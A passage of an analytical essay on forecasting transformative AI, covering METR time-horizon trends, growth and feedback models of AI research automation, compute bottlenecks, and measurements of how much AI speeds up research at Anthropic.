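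Part of this criticism doesn't apply to time horizons. Hours are a unit people already use for other purposes, and a 160-hour task is ten times as long as a 16-hour one. Anyone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks can get an answer from the graph without deciding how much cleverer that makes the AI. But Lewis is right that the graph doesn't show whether going from one day to one month is a bigger step than going from one minute to one hour. The same problem is more obvious with loss. As loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, models went from GPT-4 to ones that answer famous open problems, and Pachocki concedes that it wasn't obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

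### Why the line might bend

A steady doubling of time horizons could come from fairly ordinary work. Suppose a model makes a fatal mistake on average once every m hours of human-equivalent work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then e^(−t/m), so its 50% horizon is about 0.69m. If developers halve the rate of fatal mistakes, the horizon doubles, and if each new release removes the same share of the remaining mistakes, the graph is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This would explain the trend without invoking general intelligence. It also suggests that the trend could end as mistakes become rarer, because those that occur only once in a month's work are slow to find.

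Nobody has established that this is the real mechanism. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, instead links the recent speed-up to the growing use of reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the same past trend but leads to a different forecast. The post predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable fraction of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is about the same as the post's 3.5 months, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

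An S-curve also looks like an exponential in its early part. Its standard form is:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date when y reaches half of K, and r is the early growth rate. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − y/K). If METR's horizon had a ceiling of 2,700 hours, or about 16 working months, growth would be 1% slower than exponential at 27 hours, 10% slower at 270 hours and 50% slower at 1,350 hours. The range on METR's January doubling time is about 20% either side, so we could expect to detect the slowdown only after about 500 hours, well beyond anything METR has measured.

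METR found that an exponential fit time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and it has seen no sign of slowing. METR says it does not fit S-curves because, with only the early part of the curve, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate, but it is not evidence that growth has no ceiling.

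Ceilings are hard to estimate even in favourable conditions. Theodore Modis forecast that internet use would level off at about 72%, but it rose past that. Growth had been under way for years, and because internet use can't exceed 100%, he already knew the ceiling to within a fairly narrow band. The length of tasks AI can complete has no comparable limit, so a ceiling estimated from today's data could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

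The trend could also speed up. An AI that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such an AI is coming, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. Past data give very little indication of when, and AGI forecasts that include this speedup can shift by many years depending on how sharp forecasters assume it will be.

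### What a trend adds to a precursor claim

One advantage of a trend over a checklist is that it makes a precursor claim easier to prove wrong. In March 2025, someone who thought AI would soon stall and someone who expected time horizons to keep doubling every seven months made incompatible forecasts for late 2026. Growth was faster than both expected, though the forecast of a stall was much further off. METR's November figures can be tested the same way, since a leading horizon well below 80 hours in the summer of 2027 would mean that the 3.6-month trend had broken.

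Passing the test would do little to rule out the rival hypothesis that AI becomes excellent only where a computer can check the answer, because that hypothesis also predicts that horizons on checkable tasks will keep rising. Trends on tasks that need judgement would be a better test, but there is little evidence on them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

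On METR's task of designing new evaluations for AI, however, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). A year ago the best were "clearly below the bar". Two grades are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. But one more step up that scale would be better evidence that today's AI is on a path to TAI than another doubling of the time horizon.

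## Models of growth: compute, research effort and feedback

A trend line shows that AI is improving but not why, so people who rely on one can argue only that the trend hasn't stopped yet. To build a growth model, a modeller identifies the processes that drive progress, such as spending on compute and the work of researchers, measures how fast each is growing, and calculates when together they will reach a level the modeller thinks is enough for TAI or a stage on the way to it.

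Forecasting transformative AI requires measurements of inputs such as compute and research effort, a model of how quickly those inputs improve AI, and the threshold of capability at which AI becomes transformative. People have decent measurements of the inputs but disagree about the model, and nobody has measured the threshold.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report of over 200 pages that estimated when TAI would arrive from the compute needed to train it. Cotra took the human brain as the reference point, since it is the one system known to have general intelligence. The method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* outlines, goes roughly like this:

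1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
2. Estimate how much compute it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a neural network that does about as much.
3. Lower that figure each year, because algorithms improve.
4. Estimate how much compute a developer could afford each year, given the price of chips and the money available.
5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable compute exceeds the required compute.

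The second step is the hardest, and Cotra used several "anchors" for it. The lowest is the computation a brain does between birth and adulthood, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest is all the computation done by nervous systems throughout evolution, about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between. According to Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of the probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

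Cotra estimated a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, but later moved the median to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes the premises of Cotra's Bio Anchors report as "impressively correct" and its conclusion as twenty years too late. Cotra correctly predicted that compute would keep growing steadily, but underestimated algorithmic progress, and that error was enough to move the forecast by decades. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for training every two or three years, whereas later research suggests that they cut it to a third every year, which means halving it every seven or eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years reduces the compute needed by a factor of 16, while cutting it to a third every year reduces it by a factor of about 59,000.

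But the judgement "twenty years too late" assumes that TAI will arrive in the early 2030s, which we can't yet know. We can fairly say that one input was wrong and that correcting it brings the date forward. We can also say that the lowest anchor was too low for the algorithms of its day, because outside estimates put GPT-4's training well above 10²⁴ operations and GPT-4 was not transformative.

Karnofsky wrote on his blog Cold Takes that the method gave the best available estimate but was better at setting bounds on the date than at pinpointing it. He also contrasted it with climate modelling, which many experts have worked on for decades.

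### From a threshold to a takeoff

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve on a schedule, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model (2023) lets AI speed up that improvement. As the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) outlines, Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and assumed that AI could do each task once its effective compute passed some level. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so a model trained with ten times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

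Davidson then guessed how much effective compute AI would need to do all the tasks, and how much less it would need to do 20% of them. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks, so more research gets done, chips and software improve faster, and effective compute grows faster still. Davidson called the move from 20% to 100% "takeoff". The further apart the two compute levels are, the longer takeoff lasts and the more time society has to notice what is happening.

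Davidson's model, with his own settings, gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since grown faster than he expected, and the model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s when its inputs are updated. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI that also tracks the wider economy, gives 2034. Both models still take the compute needed for AGI from Cotra's brain comparison, so they better describe how AI gets to that level of compute without adding evidence that the level is right.

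### The feedback equation

The core of these models is an equation that economists first used for technology in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

dA/dt = d × A^(1−b) × R^k

The left side is the speed at which software improves, and d is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent k measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If k is 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. With constant effort, software improves by a constant percentage each year if b is 0, and by a constant absolute amount, which is a shrinking percentage, if b is 1. Economists have found that in industries from farming to semiconductors, b is well above zero and steady growth has needed ever more researchers.

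So when people do all the research, software progress slows down unless the number of researchers keeps rising. That changes if AI does the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so in the simplest case R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes:

growth rate of A = d × A^(k−b)

Each doubling of A takes 2^(b−k) times as long as the one before, so growth speeds up if k is greater than b and slows down if k is smaller.

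Suppose b is 1 and the first doubling takes a year. At k = 1, every doubling takes a year, so ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, take ten years. At k = 1.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and ten take 5.8 years. At k = 0.8, each takes about 15% more time than the last, and ten take 20 years. The early years look similar, since the second doubling takes about ten and a half months at k = 1.2 and just under fourteen at k = 0.8.

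At k = 1.2 the doubling times also add up to a finite total, so A becomes infinite after 7.7 years. Real software must have limits, so the equation is useful only well before that point.

In this equation, if k is 0.8 and b is 1, progress slows down even when AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good left out this possibility in 1965, when he wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Because automating research doesn't guarantee faster progress, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate it from what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up even if compute and the number of human researchers stay fixed.

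In a note on the paper by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, METR (2026) points out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to model development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The weak kind is not new, since engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades. Anyone who cites a feedback loop as evidence that today's AI is a precursor of TAI therefore needs to say how strong the loop is.

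### How strong the loop is now

The ratio k/b can be estimated from history. If software efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, then b times the growth of A must equal k times the growth of R, which gives:

k/b = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the ratio 1, exactly on the border. An earlier forecast by Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range of about 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle.

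They also drop the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to A. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort, but either link could be weak. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

(k/b) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index, used here to measure capability, rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows 2.7-fold, so gaining one point takes software that is roughly 15% more efficient. With k/b at 1, the loop sustains itself only if that extra point raises research effort by 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

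The actual gain was probably smaller than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. Even if that is right, the gain is only about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up.

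The engineers probably overestimated their speed-up, and engineering is only part of research, both of which would make 9% too high. But 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI went from being of doubtful use to very useful, so it presumably understates AI's effect by the end of that period.

The threshold is no firmer than the estimate. The paper lists several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and they imply very different thresholds if research effort triples every year:

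| Yearly gain in software efficiency | k/b | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training of small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (early training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

The threshold is below 9% under the last estimate, so self-sustaining acceleration would already have begun, but it is still far off under the first. Research effort has probably grown faster than threefold since companies began using coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The economists say their evidence is too thin to settle the matter, and METR describes the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft.

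Company budgets offer another way to estimate how much research effort responds to capability. A company that spends its money well puts more into inputs that contribute more, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI models indicates how much its research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a factor of about 0.15 to 0.3, which converts a gain in capability into an equivalent gain in the number of AI workers. For the estimated response to reach 15%, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI models.

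No company publishes this share. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That implies it started at 1% or less, so the loop can't have been strong for long. The factor of 0.15 to 0.3 comes partly from a 2023 study, though, and may be out of date.

### Bottlenecks

Many people who accept the equation doubt that AI could supply all the research effort, because AI research consists largely of training models to test ideas, and training takes chips. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into the final training of its products, and the rest went into experiments. If the company had suddenly gained a million AI researchers, most of them would have had to wait for chips.

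Economists write this trade-off as:

R = (½E^ρ + ½N^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the compute available for experiments and N is the number of researchers, human or AI, both set to 1 today. The number ρ measures how well one can replace the other. The weights of ½ are only for illustration. If E stays fixed while N grows, research effort rises as follows:

| ρ | 1,000 times as many researchers | Unlimited researchers |
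|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times the effort | no limit |
| −0.15 | 13 times | about 100 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Small differences in ρ therefore decide whether AI researchers could set off an intelligence explosion or only double the pace of progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of the analysis found that they replace each other easily. Another, which assumed that useful experiments grow with the size of the leading models, found that they hardly replace each other at all. Whitfill also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

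People who expect fast progress have several replies. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would move to research that needs fewer experiments. Compute can also grow, since better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this is clearly happening already within individual companies. But this loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

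Compute could also hold back progress at the final training stage. The table of estimates above shows algorithms improving faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only at large scale. In an extreme version, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the level of software. Better software then helps only until A catches up with T, after which further progress requires a bigger cluster. The paper responds that companies may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up, and that they would have looked for other kinds if compute had stood still. Nobody can check this, because compute has kept growing.

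A feedback loop can also work for a while and then stop. Suppose that training has two parts, each taking half the compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part came to need no compute at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Until then, a company would see its progress accelerate, much as it would at the start of a self-sustaining process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others. METR's finding that capabilities inside Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as before fits a growth spurt and the start of a self-sustaining process equally well.

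The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving AI software, and software improvements are fairly easy to check. The paper therefore includes a version with two kinds of capability, one that feeds back into research and one that matters to the rest of the economy. The first can accelerate while the second barely changes. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration, though a narrow system might happen to find a method, such as a much better way of learning from experience, that carries over to everything else. The rival hypothesis that AI becomes excellent only where a computer can check the answer could therefore be true even if the loop turns out to be strong.

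### Two models of the timeline

Some forecasters use these ideas to predict dates. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 has three stages. In the first, AI learns to automate coding. This stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the second, AI acquires research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself until it nears the limits of what is possible.

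Thomas Kwa of METR thought this model was too complicated and built a smaller one in about 15 hours. He describes it in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

| | AI Futures Project | Kwa |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 33 | 8 |
| Main evidence about AI | METR's time horizons, with coding speed-ups and revenue added in 2026 | Growth of software efficiency, and the share of research tasks AI could do in January 2026 |
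| Skills | Coding and research taste treated separately | One set of research tasks |
| Can AI do all the work? | Yes, at some finite level of capability | It gets ever closer but never quite does |
| Central result | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland), as of spring 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated in 2032 |
| Biggest uncertainty | Whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially | How quickly software gets harder to improve, and how much compute each step of automation takes |

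Kwa uses the feedback equation with research effort split into labour and compute:

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1−b)

f = 1 / (1 + (H / (C × A))^v)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so if AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining one gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ correspond to k, for labour and compute respectively. The second equation has the same S-shape as METR's curve for success rates. H is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how steeply the share rises.

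Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks, software efficiency was growing fivefold a year, and compute was growing 2.6-fold a year. Together, these growth rates make effective compute grow about 13-fold a year. In the middle of his range for v, AI needs roughly 20 times more effective compute to go from 50% of tasks to 73%, another 20-fold increase to reach 88%, and about a million times more than at 50% to reach 99%. At 13-fold a year, a millionfold increase takes a little under five and a half years. Starting below 50% and allowing for slower compute growth after 2029 moves the date from 2031 to about 2032.

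Kwa also estimates that by 2035 research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher. In his model, once AI does nearly everything, software progress becomes self-sustaining only if α × v is greater than b. He deliberately chose conservative ranges that rule this out, with α × v never above 0.23 and b never below 0.3. If his curve for f is right, steady growth in compute and software is therefore enough to bring nearly full automation in the early 2030s, without an intelligence explosion.

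The AI Futures Project's forecast depends much more on one disputed assumption. The forecasters prefer a time-horizon curve that bends upward and reaches infinity at a finite level of effective compute. According to Kwa, changing the parameter that controls this bend can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo found that replacing the bend with ordinary exponential growth, while keeping everything else the same, delayed his date by five years, to 2034.

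Changes to the model's structure have mattered as much. The December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later than the group's earlier model, which was behind the scenario *AI 2027*, mainly because the forecasters changed the model, not because of new evidence. The earlier model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve, which amounts to setting b to 0, and one part of it contained a programming mistake.

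Three months later the forecasts moved again, this time to earlier dates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had revised their estimates of how long time horizons take to double, to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. Measurement supported the new doubling times, but the lower requirement rested on his favorable general impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

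In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project tried to depend less on that guess by adding forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the speed-up forecast has three inputs. Kokotajlo's values are a twofold speed-up today, five months for the gain (the speed-up minus 1) to double, and a twentyfold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If today's speed-up were only 1.04-fold, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest possible value, it would take about 45 months. Even a large error in today's speed-up would therefore shift the forecast by about two years, far less than a single parameter can shift the time-horizon version.

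The time-horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. It is a weak reason, because all three methods feed into the same model of compute and software, and the same few people chose the parameter values. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concede that they may have favoured values that fitted what they already believed.

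### Checking a process before it ends

A growth model, like a trend line, can turn out to be wrong long before the date it gives for TAI. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought benchmark trends would more likely than not slow within a year or two, as growth in reinforcement learning ran out. In November 2026 METR's doubling time was 3.6 months, shorter than either forecaster had assumed in the spring. That is evidence against the slowdown and for the earlier TAI dates.

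The inputs to these models are easier to check than the assumed relationships between them. Kwa doubts that anyone could test his model on past data, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the AI companies to test influential models as rigorously as climate models, by challenging their assumptions and comparing their forecasts with what happens. But there are perhaps two years of data on the automation of AI research, compared with decades of temperature records for climate models.

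The larger problem is that some of these models assume that nearly all research will eventually be automated. Kwa's curve for f approaches 100% by construction, so if effective compute keeps growing, 99% automation must happen at some point, and the model only calculates when. The AI Futures Project's curve passes through 100%. Kwa chose an S-curve for convenience, because it is the simplest shape that stays between 0 and 1. If a fifth of research tasks need a kind of judgement that more compute doesn't bring, the curve would level off at 80%, the remaining human work would cap the labour speed-up at five, and 99% automation would never happen.

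As with time horizons, early data can't easily show whether such a ceiling exists. Kwa also chose the 99% target, and the same arithmetic with a 99.9% target would add nearly three years.

Kwa might reply that levelling off is also an assumption, and that AI has repeatedly passed its supposed limits. It is reasonable to expect this to continue, but the evidence for it is AI's record, not the model's equations. People who already expect it will find the model useful for estimating dates, but the model gives others no reason to change their minds.

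Kwa calls the outcome of his model "clearly transformative AI", but the model's output is research on AI software, and it does not include the economy. To produce a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, better AI would at least have to alter medicine, energy, manufacturing or some other large part of life, and none of the model's eight parameters describes that step.

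## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

Every growth model with a feedback loop needs a figure for how much AI adds to AI research, and modellers have mostly had to guess it. This figure is the most important evidence on whether a feedback loop has begun, because if AI adds little to research, no loop exists yet, however well models do on tests. Researchers can also measure the effect now, without assuming that TAI is on its way.

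Someone who says that AI makes research "twice as fast" could mean any of these:

- A particular task, such as fixing a bug, takes half the time with AI.
- Each researcher gets twice as much useful work done in a week, counting the parts of the job where AI doesn't help.
- AI models improve twice as fast as they used to.

A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI halves that time. The same work now takes 30 hours, so the researcher's output rises by a third. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each, the extra output makes software improve only about 15% faster. Model progress speeds up by even less, because part of it comes from bigger training runs.

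### Time on a task

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). The tasks were real work, from bug fixes to new features, in open-source projects that the developers had worked on for years. METR randomly decided which tasks a developer could use AI for, so each developer worked both with and without AI, and differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

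In one study of AI-assisted coding, most developers chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?*, the developers expected AI to speed them up by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterwards still believed that it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, one of the study's authors, told IBM that he couldn't yet explain the gap. One participant, Quentin Anthony, suggested that asking a model to solve a whole problem is like pressing a button that works 1% of the time, and that people keep pressing it because it is more fun than the alternative.

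The slowdown no longer applies to current tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour. The developers also knew their projects so well that they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. Their misjudgement of their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of staff estimating their own speed-up.

METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), it concluded that the data gave an unreliable signal. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

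When developers keep tasks that suit AI out of METR's experiment, the estimate of how much time AI saves comes out too low. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't speed up the rest. AI then saves 2.5 hours out of ten, or 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five suitable tasks out of the experiment, METR sees seven tasks on which AI saves one hour, or 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. It is probably also missing data on the developers who have adopted AI most eagerly, and this problem will get worse as AI improves and fewer developers agree to work without it.

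METR (2026) also surveyed people in May about how AI had affected their work. Their median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 and their speed by 3. Speed can rise more than value if people spend the time they save on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Respondents recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, reported a twofold gain for March 2026 and predicted a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027.

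March 2025 falls in the middle of the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but the trial is a reason to trust the upward trend in the survey answers more than their size. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day (added it to the company's shared code base) in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code rather than only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures the number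 of lines and not their quality.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* reports that in May Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures show that Claude has become much better at coding, but they don't measure how much more research gets done.

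A simple bottleneck calculation suggests caution. If coding was half of a researcher's job and becomes free, the researcher can spend all 40 hours on the other half, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and gets through twice as much of it. Total output at most doubles. In general, if coding took a share β of the time and AI makes it g times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

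With β at 0.5, coding eight times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.8, and no value of g gives more than 2.

Thomas Kwa of METR noticed that this calculation doesn't fit Anthropic's data. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, a researcher who does twice as much of everything else can use only twice as much code, but code output rose eightfold. Kwa (2026) infers that extra code must partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. The alternative is that most of the new code is worth very little.

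His basic model is a standard one from economics:

Y = N^β × O^(1−β)

Y is research output, N is the amount of code and O is everything else. If β is 0.5 and N grows eightfold while O stays the same, Y rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. For each value of σ, he calculated how much faster coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times the code, assuming they divide their time sensibly.

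| σ | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (code replaces other work badly) | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (the basic model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 3 (code replaces other work well) | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

Output per researcher hardly changes from row to row. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become almost effortless, which would free most of their week for other work. If it's a good substitute, they code nearly all the time, so a modest speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold increase. The stability is partly luck, because the calculation is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen about 7.4 times, which is close to the increase here.

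The result is much more sensitive to β, coding's share of the job, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 for simplicity. If that share were 30%, the basic model would give 1.9 instead of 2.8.

It also treats a line written in 2026 as equal to a line written in 2024, which is the main point on which Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Developers in the 2025 trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy (an estimate Kwa calls "sketchy"), the real increase is 4.4-fold. Also accounting for AI helping more with unimportant code brings the multiplier on output per researcher to between 1.8 and 2.1. Rush thinks the real increase in code might be only about 2.5-fold after also discounting very low-value code, in which case the basic model would give a multiplier of 1.6.

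Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, yet code per person rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters. He estimates that coding agents alone multiply output per researcher by about 2.5. That estimate is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about which lines of code matter, which outsiders can't check because only Anthropic has the code.

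None of this contradicts Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a rough formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling it takes a 3.5-fold gain. Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at fourfold in March. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt says this could mean that AI is as useful to the company as having each employee do four hours of work in every hour, which he thought very unlikely.

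### An open contest

A contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of what kind of contribution AI makes, which lines of code don't show. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Anyone can submit, and every improvement is recorded publicly. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speedup. In April, METR (2026) classified each record by how original the idea was and where it came from.

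Four of the records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. Small companies built these agents specially for research and optimisation. The improvements were real, but METR rated all of them shallow or moderate. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR warns against reading much into this, because four records picked at random from recent human ones would look about the same. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how much compute they used or how many attempts failed. METR (2026) notes that reports of AI solving hard optimisation problems are also difficult to generalise from, because they favour successes.

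The human records may be more informative. Ideas that contestants imported from published work made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they adapted made it 3 times as fast, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times as fast. These factors multiply to roughly the total speedup of 31 times. The imported and adapted ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, so an AI that could only find and apply other people's ideas could have done much of this work.

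But the easy gains ran out. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, a method of adjusting a network's weights called Muon, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. After that, a third of the records relied on one. Early automation might therefore speed up research a lot for a while and then slow down, unless AI gets better at inventing. The contest also covers only one part of AI development, at a tiny scale, and many tricks that help a small model don't help a large one.

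### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has twice examined Anthropic's own evidence in detail. In May it reviewed part of a risk report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, relying partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because too few people had answered, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

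METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field, not because of the survey. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

By August Anthropic was less sure of its position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's next risk report described research as significantly faster with AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one indicator in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but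 thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR carried out this review as part of a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, as well as data on algorithmic efficiency, compute, headcount and code output. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

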